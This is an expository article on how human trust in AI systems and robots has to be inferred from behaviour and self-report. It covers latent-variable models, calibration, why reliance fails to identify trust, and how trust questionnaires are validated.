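# Why a User's Trust in an AI or Robot Must Be Inferred from Behaviour and Self-Report

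## What trust in a machine means, and what makes a variable latent

People who work with automated systems, from autopilots to medical software, have to decide how much to rely on them. Psychologists and engineers call the attitude behind those decisions trust, and they have studied it since the 1980s. For AI alone, Benk, Kerstan and colleagues (2024), in *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI*, counted 1,156 articles published between 2000 and 2023 that measured people's trust. Because trust is a state of mind, researchers cannot observe it directly and have to infer it from people's behaviour and self-reports.

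A person and a robot arm are clearing a table together. When the arm moves towards a wine glass, the person stops it. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) describes this happening in a study. The robot could handle every object on the table, but inexperienced participants feared that the glass would fall and break. The robot detects only that somebody stopped it. To infer that person's trust, it needs a definition of trust and some account of how trust is reflected in people's behaviour.

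### Trust as an attitude

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. Most researchers on automation use this definition. Under it, the person at the table would not need to trust the arm if they knew for certain that it would succeed, or if nothing could break.

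Writers before Lee and See had defined trust as an expectation, a willingness to act, or the risky act itself. Lee and See order these definitions using a model from social psychology, in which a person's judgements about a thing shape their attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. They define trust as the attitude. They argue that defining it as an intention or a behaviour mixes the effects of trust with those of everything else that influences behaviour.

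*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), an older account of trust between people in organisations, describes the steps in more detail. A person first judges how trustworthy the other party seems in ability, benevolence and integrity. That judgement and the person's general readiness to trust together produce trust. The person then weighs this trust against the risk they perceive in the situation, and acts only if the trust is greater. As Mayer and colleagues put it, "one does not need to risk anything in order to trust." A supervisor who is willing to give an employee an important account already trusts the employee, but takes a risk only when they hand it over. The outcome then changes how trustworthy the other party seems.

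Mayer and colleagues define trust as the willingness to be vulnerable, whereas Lee and See place it just before that willingness. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, find the same split between research on automation, which usually describes trust as an attitude, and research on relations between people, which usually describes it as a willingness. Together, the two accounts give a sequence from judged trustworthiness to trust, then willingness to be vulnerable, and finally action, which is the only step an observer can see.

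The older account of trust between people needs some adjustment for machines, because a robot arm has no benevolence to judge. Lee and See replace the three human qualities with performance (what the machine does and how well), process (how it works) and purpose (why somebody built it). Chen and colleagues simplify further by assuming that people don't expect the robot to deceive them, so trust depends mainly on how able it seems. This assumption looks reasonable for an arm that clears tables.

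### Trust, reliance, compliance, intervention and reliability

Everyday speech runs together several things that research on trust has to keep apart. A car with driver assistance supplies an example of each.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | The attitude that the automated partner will help achieve one's goals under uncertainty and vulnerability | The driver feels confident that the car will keep its distance in heavy traffic |
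| Reliance | Letting the partner do the task, or using its output | The driver leaves the cruise control on |
| Compliance | Following the partner's recommendation or alarm | The driver brakes when the collision warning sounds |
| Intervention | Stopping, overriding or taking over from the partner | The driver switches the cruise control off and brakes by foot |
| Reliability | How often the partner in fact succeeds | The share of slowdowns that the car handles correctly |

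*Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021), a review of how researchers measure trust, treats reliance as passive and compliance as active. A person relies on a smoke detector by sleeping soundly because it is silent, and complies with it by getting out of bed when it sounds. Some experimenters count agreement with a machine as compliance only if the person had first reached a different answer, so that they don't credit the machine with decisions the person had already made.

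People sometimes trust a system they don't rely on, or rely on one they don't trust. Lee and See point out that an operator may trust a system and intend to use it but lack the time to switch it on. Benk and colleagues describe the opposite case, "reliance without trust". A physician who accepts a medical AI's prediction relies on it, whatever the physician thinks of it. Mayer and colleagues give a similar example between people, in which an employee cooperates with a distrusted colleague because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any harm. This cooperation looks like trust to an onlooker. Reliance is therefore a proxy for trust, meaning an observable quantity that stands in for a hidden one.

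### Calibration

A person's trust in a machine should match what the machine can do, and this match is called calibration. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds the machine's capability. It leads to misuse, in which people rely on the machine where they should not. They use "distrust" for trust that falls short of capability, which leads to disuse, in which people go without help they could have had.

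Their examples come from transport and industry. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it crashed the aircraft. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined their benefit. This kind of harm is easier to overlook because it does not cause a crash. Trust is inferred in these cases too, as an explanation for the crews' recorded failure to intervene.

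Calibration concerns the level of trust, but trust can also go wrong in how it varies. Lee and See use "resolution" to mean how finely trust varies with differences in capability. If a user trusts a poor system about as much as an excellent one, that trust has low resolution. Specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular function or moment. A driver may be right to trust a car on the motorway but not in a car park.

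Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, define calibration by comparing the probability that a machine succeeds at a task (P_auto) with the user's estimate of that probability (P_trust). The user overtrusts if P_trust > P_auto and undertrusts if P_trust < P_auto. They tested people with a simulated drone that looked for potholes in a road. At each checkpoint, participants chose between the drone's automatic inspection and checking the image themselves. The automatic inspection was 90% reliable in good weather and 50% in bad, while the designers had chosen images that people would judge correctly more than 75% of the time on average. A participant whose trust suited the good weather would therefore overtrust the drone in bad weather if that trust stayed the same. An indicator on the screen displayed the drone's reliability throughout, but overtrusting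 participants who received no additional warning did not change their choices.

This definition makes trust an estimate of a probability, which in Lee and See's scheme is a judgement about the machine and not yet an attitude towards it. But an attitude has no natural unit, so anyone who says that a person's trust is "too high" needs to convert it into a quantity such as a probability. Okamura and Yamada still could not measure this probability, P_trust, directly, so they took a participant's choice of the automatic inspection to mean that the participant rated the drone's ability above their own. This gives only an inequality, not the size of the difference.

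### What makes a variable latent

A latent variable is an unobserved quantity that researchers infer from its assumed effects on things they do observe. On a school test, for example, the examiner sees a student's answers and infers the student's ability from them. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, illustrate the idea with two imaginary siblings and the question "2 + 2 = …". John's intelligence is two standard deviations below the population mean, and his probability of answering correctly is 0.70. Jane's is one standard deviation above the mean, and her probability is 0.99. Intelligence affects each sibling's probability of answering this and every other question on the test correctly, without determining what either will write.

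Trust is latent only in the sense that no existing instrument measures it directly. Some textbooks define latent variables more strictly, as impossible to measure. Bollen (2002), in *Latent Variables in Psychology and the Social Sciences*, objects that we can't know a variable will never be measurable, since someone may yet invent an instrument.

The basic measurement model fits on one line:

observation = f(latent state) + noise, or y = f(θ) + ε

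Here θ is the person's trust at some moment, y is what the researcher records, f is the rule that links them, and ε is everything else that affects the record. In the simplest version, f leaves θ unchanged, so the record is the true value plus an error that averages out to zero. Chen and colleagues treat questionnaire answers this way, with a participant's ratings following a bell curve around their real trust. For an act that either happens or does not, such as stopping the arm, f instead gives the probability of the act, and the noise is the variation in whether people with the same trust stop the arm or let it go on.

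The model's main assumption is that the latent state causes the observations. In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue that a measure is valid if and only if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the measurements. Correlation is not enough, so a count of the robot's past successes does not measure its user's trust, even though the two would probably correlate well, because the successes are a cause of trust and not an effect.

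Many latent variable models also assume local independence, which means that once trust is held fixed, one observation carries no information about another. Suppose a user in a hurry lets the robot arm proceed and then ticks the most favourable box on a questionnaire. An analyst who assumes local independence will count these as two separate pieces of evidence for high trust, although haste produced both.

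According to Bollen, the common forms of the model also assume that the observations do not affect the latent variable. This assumption looks doubtful for trust. A person who lets the robot carry the glass then sees what happens to it, and in Mayer and colleagues' account, that outcome affects the person's later trust. Researchers usually handle this by dividing time into steps, so that trust at one step affects the act at that step, and the outcome affects trust at the next.

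It is also unclear whether the model describes one person or a group. John's 0.70 may mean that he would answer correctly on seven tries out of ten, or that 70% of people at his level always get the question right and the other 30% always get it wrong. Test scores collected once from many people cannot separate these readings, and Borsboom and colleagues conclude that the standard model explains almost nothing about processes inside one person. A model that sorts trusting users from distrustful ones may therefore still fail to track how one user's trust changes over an afternoon. Tracking that requires observing the same person repeatedly and modelling the changes explicitly.

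Treating trust as a single number θ is also a choice. Kohn and colleagues report evidence that trust and distrust are separate dimensions rather than two ends of one scale, although most questionnaires and models use only one dimension.

### From an observation to a belief

An estimator can use such a model to infer the hidden state from observations. Suppose an examiner knows that a pupil is either at John's level or at Jane's, and thinks the two equally likely. The pupil answers "2 + 2" correctly. The probability that the pupil is at Jane's level rises only from 50% to about 59%, because most people at either level get the question right. A wrong answer would have lowered it to about 3%.

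The examiner's pair of probabilities is a belief in the technical sense, meaning the estimator's probability distribution over the possible values of the hidden quantity. This is different from the user's own opinions about the machine. Chen and colleagues' robot holds a belief over seven levels of trust, which consists of seven probabilities that add up to one. After each action by the user, the robot raises or lowers the probability of each level according to how likely that action was at that level.

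When a person stops the robot from taking a wine glass, the robot can infer that low trust is more likely than it was before. How much more likely depends on how often trusting people also protect a wine glass. If the person had let the robot take a plastic bottle, the robot would have learned little, because even a distrustful person has no reason to guard a bottle that cannot break. A teacher likewise learns little about a student from a right answer to an easy question.

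### Three families of evidence and two obstacles

Kohn and colleagues sort measures of trust into three families. In self-report, people answer questions about their own attitudes, beliefs, intentions or behaviour. Behavioural measures record what people do with the system, such as whether they follow its advice, check its work or take over from it. Physiological measures record bodily responses such as eye movements, sweating, heart rate and brain activity. Their review lists sixteen kinds of self-report measure, nine behavioural and four physiological.

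Self-report, physiological and behavioural measures relate to different stages in the chain from trustworthiness to action. Kohn and colleagues match self-report to judged trustworthiness, general readiness to trust and trust itself. Physiological signals may reflect trust, but sweating and heart rate may also reflect perceived risk. Behavioural measures relate to the final stage, action. Kohn and colleagues acknowledge that these are not, strictly speaking, measures of trust, although they are commonly called that.

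A user's trust is hard to track from moment to moment because it can't be observed directly and users can't be asked about it continuously. Every record of trust contains noise and the influence of other things. A questionnaire interrupts the task, which can change the task and worsen performance, so researchers ask rarely, or wait until the end and rely on the participant's memory. Okamura and Yamada consider self-report too intrusive to use in applied settings at all. Even perfectly accurate answers would leave gaps between questions, during which the robot may drop something and the user's trust may change. And even if users could answer every second without distraction, their answers would only approximate the underlying attitude.

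## Why the same behaviour fits different levels of trust

A machine can record people's behaviour without interrupting them. A car can log each time its driver lets it park itself, and a robot arm can log each time someone stops it. But trust is only one of many reasons people rely on a machine, so two people who trust it very differently may treat it the same way.

### Other reasons to rely on a machine

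In Lee and See's account, trust combines with other attitudes to produce an intention to rely on automation. These include how busy people feel, how much effort it takes to engage the automation, how much risk they perceive, and how confident they are of doing the job themselves. Even when people intend to rely on a machine, a mistake in setting it up can prevent them from doing so. People also experiment, accepting worse results for a while to learn how a machine behaves. Instructions and the lack of any alternative, which are causes outside the person, also affect reliance.

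Each of these can lead people to rely on a system without trusting it, and most can also stop people who trust it from relying on it. The table gives invented cases of drivers whose cars can park themselves.

| Cause | Relies with little trust | Trusts but does not rely |
|---|---|---|
| Self-confidence | A poor parker doubts the system but doubts themselves more | An expert parker thinks the system good and themselves better |
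| Workload | A driver with two quarrelling children in the back lets the car park | A driver in dense traffic has no attention to spare for starting the system |
| Perceived risk | In an empty car park, the driver lets a doubtful system try | Next to a very expensive car, the driver won't accept even a small chance of a scrape |
| Effort | The system starts by itself, and switching it off takes four menus | The space is so easy that setting up the system takes longer than parking |
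| Alternatives | A driver with a stiff neck cannot look behind | The system does not work on streets without road markings |
| Instructions | An employer requires its drivers to use the system | A hire company forbids it |
| Curiosity | The driver wants to see what the system will do | The driver wants to check that they can still park by hand |

These causes interact. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), an influential review of how people use automation, names trust, mental workload and risk as influences, and warns that interactions between the factors and large differences between individuals make use hard to predict. According to *Trust, risk perception, and intention to use autonomous vehicles*, a later literature survey, the 1997 paper sets out fourteen interrelated factors. To isolate trust, a researcher would have to know how all of them combine, and whether they combine in the same way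 for everyone.

In *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022) suspect that mixing up trust and reliance has produced contradictory findings about explainable AI (systems that show users how they reach their outputs). They compare two experiments that were meant to measure trust. Lai and Tan asked people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, and defined trust as the share of cases in which people relied on the machine's prediction. Highlighted text and worked examples raised that share. Cheng and colleagues showed people an algorithm that decided university admissions, measured trust with a questionnaire, and found that explanations made no difference to it.

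Explanations may have raised trust in one experiment and not in the other. They may also have raised reliance for another reason, such as by making the prediction easier to use. Scharowski and colleagues recommend measuring both trust and reliance, because an attitude affects how likely a behaviour is but does not determine it. They cite an experiment in which people rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them.

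### Two users who behave alike

A small model shows how serious the problem is. Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, describe a rule that Gao and Lee proposed in 2006: a person's preference for the automation over manual control equals their trust minus their self-confidence. The following example is invented, but it builds on that rule. Let T be a user's trust in a robot and C the user's self-confidence, both between 0 and 1, and let the probability that the user relies on the robot be

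P(rely) = S(4(T − C)), where S(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

S is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When T equals C, the user relies on the robot half the time. The coefficient 4 sets how sharply the probability changes with the difference between T and C.

Maria is an experienced worker who thinks well of the robot (T = 0.8) and fairly well of herself (C = 0.6). Paul is new to the job and has a low opinion of the robot (T = 0.4) and a lower one of himself (C = 0.2). The difference T − C is 0.2 for both, so both rely on the robot with probability S(0.8), or 69% of the time.

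More data of this kind would not distinguish Maria from Paul. After 100 decisions by either user, an estimator could determine T − C to within about 0.1, and after 10,000 decisions to within about 0.01. Because T and C both lie between 0 and 1, it could also rule out any trust below 0.2. But every value from 0.2 to 1 would remain possible, each paired with a suitable level of self-confidence. If the estimator initially assigned equal probabilities to the user being Maria or Paul, those probabilities would still be equal after 10,000 decisions, since every act was exactly as probable for one as for the other.

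Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data of the available kind would determine its exact value. In this example, T − C is identifiable from reliance if the coefficient is known, but T itself is not.

Leaving self-confidence out of an estimator can hide the problem. If its designers assume C = 0.5 for everyone, it will put both users' trust at 0.7, which is a little too low for Maria and much too high for Paul. Now suppose Paul takes a course and his self-confidence rises to 0.5, while his opinion of the robot stays the same. His reliance drops from 69% to 40%, so the estimator lowers its figure for his trust from 0.7 to 0.4. This looks like a loss of trust in the robot, although his trust was 0.4 all along.

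Watching people for longer does not necessarily help either. In Gao and Lee's model, trust moves at each step some fraction of the way towards what the user believes about the automation's capability, and self-confidence moves by the same fraction towards what the user believes about their own. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the new preference, which is trust minus self-confidence, depends only on the old preference, the gap between the two beliefs, and chance. Even a perfect record of preference over time therefore cannot determine trust or self-confidence separately. A researcher who also knew what the user believed about each capability could infer more, but only by relying on that extra knowledge and on the model's assumptions about how trust and self-confidence change.

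Behaviour is even less informative when it stops varying. Lee and See describe how trust and reliance reinforce each other, which can lead people to adopt either fully automatic or fully manual control. A person who trusts a machine slightly more than a colleague does may switch it on, see it work and come to trust it more. The colleague stays with manual control and, with many kinds of machine, never sees evidence that would change their mind. Someone who relies on a machine every time shows only that their trust is high enough to outweigh everything else, whether by a little or a lot.

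### What would tell them apart

Measuring Maria's self-confidence, C, would determine her trust. If C is 0.6, the estimator adds the difference of 0.2 and gets a trust of 0.8. Testing her skill would not be enough, because her decision depends on how good she thinks she is, which may differ from how good she actually is.

An experimenter could instead change one cause and leave the other alone. Training that raises both users' self-confidence by 0.1 would not help, because each would then rely on the robot 60% of the time and they would look as similar as before. The experimenter has to bring self-confidence to the same known level in both, perhaps by giving them a manual task that neither has ever tried. If self-confidence fell to 0.1 for both, Maria would rely on the robot 94% of the time and Paul 77%, and about fifty decisions would usually be enough to tell them apart. The unfamiliar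 task must not also change how risky the work seems or how hard it is, because those affect reliance too.

A staged failure by the robot would lower trust, ideally without changing self-confidence. If Maria's reliance then fell from 69% to 50%, her trust must have dropped by 0.2, but the experimenter still wouldn't know its level. Finding the level requires knowing how failures affect trust. If a failure always halved trust, Maria's reliance would fall to 31% and Paul's only to 50%, because Maria started with more trust. An assumption about how trust changes can therefore make its level identifiable, but a wrong assumption would give a wrong estimate.

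The simplest remedy is to ask users how much they trust the system. Suppose that their ratings follow a bell curve around the true value with a standard deviation of 0.15, which is fairly imprecise. A single rating of 0.8 would still raise the estimator's probability that the user is Maria from 50% to about 97%. The estimator could not identify her from 10,000 recorded decisions, but one rating helps because this example assumes that self-confidence does not affect it. In practice it might, since someone who feels competent may also judge machines more harshly. Two people may also mean different things by the same number.

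### Behaviour gives trust no units

Even if everyone had the same self-confidence, behaviour would not determine the scale of trust. The expression 4(T − C) equals 4T − 4C. If a researcher doubles every trust value and halves its coefficient, the result is 2(2T) − 4C, which is the same number. Maria's trust is now 1.6 and Paul's is 0.8, but the model predicts the same behaviour in every situation, so no observation of what people do could favour one version over the other.

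The zero point is just as arbitrary. Adding 1 to everybody's trust and self-confidence changes no prediction either, but it raises Maria's trust from 0.8 to 1.8 and Paul's from 0.4 to 1.4, so hers is no longer twice his. Similarly, the number in 20 °C is twice the number in 10 °C, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 °F and 50 °F.

Researchers get round this by adopting a convention, such as measuring trust from 0 to 1 or setting the coefficient to 1. This makes the estimate unique, but a trust of 0.7 in one study may not be comparable to a trust of 0.7 in another. The choice of scale also matters for calibration, which compares a user's trust with the machine's real probability of success. Maria's behaviour doesn't show that a trust of 0.8 means she expects the robot to succeed eight times in ten. To find out, researchers would have to ask her a question with its own units, such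 as how many of the next ten glasses she expects the robot to carry safely.

A researcher who applies the same convention to everyone can still rank people if trust affects them all equally strongly, but it may not. Suppose a third worker, Lena, has trust that exceeds her self-confidence by 0.4, twice the margin of Maria and Paul. She decides more erratically, so her coefficient is 2, and she too will rely on the robot 69% of the time. A researcher who gives everybody the same coefficient will wrongly conclude that her margin is the same as theirs.

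### The charge that trust is a folk model

Maria and Paul have definite levels of trust because the example assigns them. Researchers disagree about whether real people do. In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) argue that research on people working with machines is prone to folk models, which are everyday explanations that pass for scientific ones. Their main example is complacency, a supposed state in which operators stop checking automation because it usually works. They say that folk models substitute one label for another instead of breaking a large concept into measurable parts, that they can't be falsified, and that people easily extend them to situations they were never meant to cover.

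This criticism applies to trust. An investigator may conclude that a crew failed to take over because it trusted the autopilot too much. If the only evidence for that trust is the failure to take over, the explanation is circular.

The charge about falsification also applies to the formula for Maria and Paul. Suppose a researcher believes Maria's trust is 0.8 and then finds that she relies on the robot only 31% of the time. The researcher can keep the belief by deciding that Maria's self-confidence must be 1.0. Unless someone measures self-confidence separately, the researcher can nearly always make an adjustment like this, so hardly any result could falsify the theory.

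Dekker and Hollnagel propose that researchers focus less on inferred states of mind and more on the characteristics of human performance. For the crew, this could mean recording how often they checked their instruments and how quickly they reacted when something changed.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2008), in *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation*, take this as an attack on all three concepts in their title, and defend them. They cite a large body of experiments to argue that researchers can measure these concepts through behaviour, bodily responses and self-report, with help from computational models, and that the concepts are distinct from performance. They also reject the charge that trust is unfalsifiable. They argue that a construct is not a statement of fact, and that its worth depends on whether researchers can measure it and use it to predict what people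 will do.

This is a good answer to the charge of relabelling if the measure of trust does not come from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. If Maria rates her trust at 0.8 and her self-confidence at 0.6 before she starts work, the formula predicts that she will rely on the robot 69% of the time. A rate of 31% would count against the formula. The answer is less convincing where the measures disagree, because a list of measures gives no reason to believe one over another.

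*MDEF-AI*, a newer framework for evaluating AI systems that advise clinicians, imposes a similar requirement. It warns that a theory with many named mental concepts may only seem to explain a lot unless researchers can measure each one independently. It therefore measures trust calibration with an index of how well confidence matches reliability, automation bias with the rate at which clinicians accept the system's errors, and cognitive load with a workload scale. With separate measures, a study can find that one concept changes while the others don't. If that never happened, there would be little reason to keep separate names for them.

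### Cause or summary

This dispute rests on an older one about what latent variables are. Borsboom and colleagues contrast two kinds of model. In a reflective model, the latent variable causes the measurements. For example, being dominant tends to make people agree that they would make good military leaders. In a formative model, the latent variable summarises the measurements. Socioeconomic status summarises things like income, education and neighbourhood, so a pay rise improves a person's status, not the other way round.

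Trust could be either a cause of the measurements or a summary of them. If Paul's low opinion of the robot makes him both stop it and rate it poorly, his trust is a cause. If a company adds up usage, ratings and complaints and calls the total a trust index, the index is a summary and need not correspond to anything in any user's mind.

Borsboom and colleagues argue that the usual measurement models, which are reflective, make sense only if the latent variable exists whether or not anyone measures it, a view they call realism. Their main argument is that a conclusion can be mistaken only if there is a fact about the matter. When a researcher concludes from a test that John is more intelligent than Jane, the statistics give the probability of a mistake, which assumes there is a fact about which of them is more intelligent. They extend the argument to estimators that hold beliefs. The probabilities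 in a belief add up to 1, so whoever sets them up treats it as certain that one of the listed values is true. By this reasoning, engineers who give a robot a belief over seven levels of trust have already assumed that its user is at one of them.

The opposite view, operationalism, treats a latent variable as nothing more than a calculation from the data. An awkward consequence is that every test defines its own variable, so two questionnaires that differed by one question would measure different things. It would make no sense to ask whether ratings or reliance gave the better estimate of a person's trust, because each would measure a different variable.

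Realists cannot prove their case just by showing that a model fits. Borsboom and colleagues cite a demonstration that coin tosses, treated as answers to test questions, fit a standard latent variable model perfectly, although no ability lies behind them. They also cite a proof which implies that two types of user, trusting and distrustful, can produce the same averages and correlations as users whose trust varies along a single scale. Such data could not show whether people differ in how much they trust a machine or in which type they belong to.

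Borsboom and colleagues illustrate why these models explain so little about any one person by imagining Einstein continuing the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He reads the numbers, tries out some rules, remembers Fibonacci and writes 13. Intelligence is not a step in this process. Weinberger objected in 2015 that if a latent variable is a cause at all, it must be a cause within a person. Borsboom (2015), in *What is causal about individual differences?*, replied that the objection shows how strong the assumptions behind these models are. Psychologists still disagree about the whole approach. Replication Index's *Attack on the Pseudometricians* (2024) defends latent variables and complains that a prominent colleague had recently compared them to the Easter bunny.

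Trust is more likely than intelligence to influence behaviour within a single person, because it can change in an afternoon. Borsboom and colleagues suggest that moods, anxiety and perhaps some attitudes vary within one person along the same dimension on which people differ. To show this for trust, researchers would have to check that the same model describes both the changes in each user's trust and the differences between users.

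Researchers who hold these positions would accept different evidence. Suppose a robot drops a glass, and afterwards its users rate their trust lower and stop the robot more often, but sweat the same amount. Dekker and Hollnagel would treat the stops as the relevant evidence, including how much more often they happen, with which objects and how late. Parasuraman and colleagues could also count the ratings, especially if a fall in a user's rating predicted their later stops better than their earlier stops did.

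A realist would want to know whether one change in the users produced both the lower ratings and the extra stopping. If it did, ratings and stopping should be unrelated among users with equal trust. The unchanged sweating would be a problem for a realist who had treated it as a measure of trust, because it should have changed too. It would not be a problem for someone who regards trust as a summary of the measures. They would choose the weights that made the index most useful, say for predicting accidents, and the weight for sweating might be zero. But different weights might best predict how long people keep using the robot. That would give two indices, and the data would not show which one should be called trust.

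## What people say: questionnaires and ratings during a task

Most researchers measure trust in a machine by asking people how much they trust it. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, cite an estimate that 89% of publications measuring trust in AI use questionnaires. Questionnaires are cheap, easy to repeat and well studied, as *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) points out. They also suit the definition of trust as an attitude, because people can report an attitude before they act on it. For example, a driver who has never switched on a parking system can still say how far they would trust it. But the accuracy of the answer depends on how well the driver knows their own mind, which Kohn and colleagues count among the weaknesses of self-report.

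### Three questionnaires

In the 1980s, Bonnie Muir wrote one of the earliest trust questionnaires, for operators supervising automatic controllers. Jian, Bisantz and colleagues developed the one now most widely used in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (1998) and published it in a journal in 2000. Kristin Schaefer wrote a third, on trust in robots, in a 2013 doctoral dissertation. *Supplementary Materials for "How to Study Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?"* reprints all three.

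| Questionnaire | Items | Sample item | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muir | 4 | "To what extent can you count on the system to do its job?" | 1 (not at all) to 10 (completely) |
| Jian and colleagues | 12 | "I am suspicious of the system's intent, action, or outputs" | 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely) |
| Schaefer | 40 | What percentage of the time will this robot "function successfully"? | 0% to 100%, in steps of ten |

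Muir's other items concern whether the user can predict the system's behaviour, whether they have faith that it will cope with future situations, and how much they trust it overall. Averaging the answers gives one score.

On Schaefer's questionnaire, people forecast how often the robot will do things such as make errors, but they also estimate how much of the time it will be friendly, lifelike or conscious. Researchers reverse the unfavourable items, so someone who expects errors 20% of the time scores 80 on that item. An average of 70% across the items therefore does not mean that the person expects the robot to succeed 70% of the time.

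In the questionnaire by Jian and colleagues, seven statements express trust and five express distrust. Some researchers subtract each distrust answer from 8 and average all twelve numbers into a single score. Others keep separate averages for trust and distrust. A single score can hide large differences between users that separate averages would show. For example, a user with no strong feelings about the system might answer 3 to every trust statement and 1 to every distrust statement. A user who finds the system dependable but is also suspicious of it might answer 6 to six of the trust statements, 5 to the seventh, and 5 to every distrust statement. Both would get a single score of 4.67.

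### How researchers check a questionnaire

Researchers first check whether people answer the items consistently with one another. The usual statistic, Cronbach's alpha, is roughly the average agreement between two halves of a questionnaire, over all the ways of halving it. If a questionnaire has k items with equal variances and an average correlation of r between them, then

α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

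A long questionnaire can get a respectable Cronbach's alpha even if its items have little in common. With an average correlation of 0.3 between items, four items give an alpha of 0.63 and twelve give 0.84. Razin and Feigh (2023), in *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model*, recommend an alpha above 0.7 for an experimental scale and above 0.8 for an established one. They also recommend keeping it below 0.95, because a higher value suggests that the items repeat each other.

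A high alpha does not show that all the items reflect the same thing, so researchers test this with confirmatory factor analysis. They specify how many latent variables (here called factors) underlie the answers and which items belong to each, then check how well this model reproduces the correlations between the items.

Scharowski and colleagues did this for the questionnaire by Jian and colleagues, replacing the word "system" with "AI". They showed 1,485 people in the United States a video of a self-driving car and a video of a chatbot. Each person saw one of the two work well and the other fail. The failing car approached a pedestrian at a crossing without seeming to slow down. The failing chatbot said that 50 is bigger than 5000 and that the sky is brown.

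| Measure of fit | Desired value | One factor | Two factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSEA (misfit, allowing for the model's complexity) | below .06 | .157 | .103 |
| SRMR (average error in the correlations) | .08 or less | .085 | .051 |
| CFI (improvement on a model with unrelated items) | .95 or more | .887 | .952 |

The one-factor model that Jian and colleagues proposed fails on all three measures. A model with separate factors for trust and distrust fits better, but still not well, since it passes two measures and clearly fails the third. Alpha was .94 for the trust items and .88 for the distrust items. The trust alpha is close to the upper limit, which is not surprising with items as similar as "dependable", "reliable" and "I can trust the system".

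A questionnaire should also give different results when trust differs. Whether the AI worked or failed accounted for 45% of the variation in trust scores, which is a very large effect. But this was an easy test, because anyone who hears a chatbot say that the sky is brown will rate it as unreliable. In Lee and See's account, that judgement about the machine comes before trust. The participants also only watched videos, so they had nothing at stake.

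A trust questionnaire with a good alpha and a good factor structure may still not predict behaviour. Schrills, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning trust in AI research*, had people classify patterns with the help of an AI, and found notably low correlations between their trust ratings and how they used its advice. People's dependence on the AI instead matched the reliability that the experimenters had told them to expect. The low correlations don't prove that the ratings were bad, because trust is only one cause of reliance.

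### Whether distrust is a separate thing

Jian and colleagues put trust and distrust at opposite ends of one scale because people's ratings of the two had a strong negative correlation. In the experiment by Scharowski and colleagues, the correlation was −.70. Because the answers were noisy, with reliabilities (Cronbach's alpha) of .94 and .88, even perfect opposites would correlate at only about −.91. Correcting for this noise gives a correlation of about −.77, so noise explains only part of the gap from −1.

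The participants also rated their emotions. Positive feelings correlated at .41 with trust and only −.17 with distrust. Negative feelings correlated at .46 with distrust and −.32 with trust. If distrust were just low trust, the correlations in each pair should be about equal in size. Scharowski and colleagues take the difference as support for treating trust and distrust as two constructs. The result agrees with an older theory in sociology, in which trust is calm and distrust brings stronger, more negative emotions.

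The wording of the items could also explain this result. All the trust items are favourable statements and all the distrust items are unfavourable. Razin and Feigh warn that such items can form separate clusters because of their wording alone, and advise caution about any factor that rests only on this division. The emotion ratings do not rule this out, because some people give high ratings whatever the statement. This habit would push all four correlations upwards and produce the same lopsided pattern.

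Researchers could test this by adding favourable statements about the absence of distrust, such as "I feel no need to check what the AI tells me". If these clustered with the suspicious statements, distrust would seem to be a real dimension. If they clustered with the other favourable statements, the second factor would probably come from the wording.

Scoring trust and distrust separately can reveal a user who is torn between them, but it can also make a careless user look torn. Someone who answers 7 to every item would be recorded as both extremely trusting and extremely distrustful. A single combined score would put the same person at 4.5, close to the midpoint of 4, because reversing the distrust items nearly offsets the high answers on the trust items.

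### Untested, altered and biased questionnaires

The questionnaire by Jian and colleagues became popular before anyone had tested it thoroughly. A database of human-robot interaction scales at George Mason University gives it a score of 46% because its development met six of thirteen guidelines. Jian and colleagues did not define trust in their paper or report any test of reliability or validity. They asked people about single words and then turned the words into statements, and it is unclear whether they tested the statements.

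Many other questionnaires have had even less scrutiny. Razin and Feigh collected 173 experiments that used self-reported trust and found 62 different questionnaires. For 24% of the questionnaires, nobody had reported any analysis of reliability or validity, and for another 24% the only evidence was Cronbach's alpha. About a third of the experiments used questions that the experimenters had developed themselves, and one in eight used a single question. Some of the questionnaires without a reported analysis may be good, but a reader can't tell which, and can't easily compare experiments that used different ones.

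Researchers also alter validated questionnaires. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications on trust in AI change the wording of the questionnaires they borrow, for example by replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence". This can affect the results because people judge a technology differently depending on what it is called. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), which examines altered versions of the questionnaire by Jian and colleagues, warns that such changes can easily compromise a validated measure. If a researcher drops the items about deception because they seem odd for a dishwasher, the result is a new questionnaire, and the original's reliability figure (alpha) does not apply to it.

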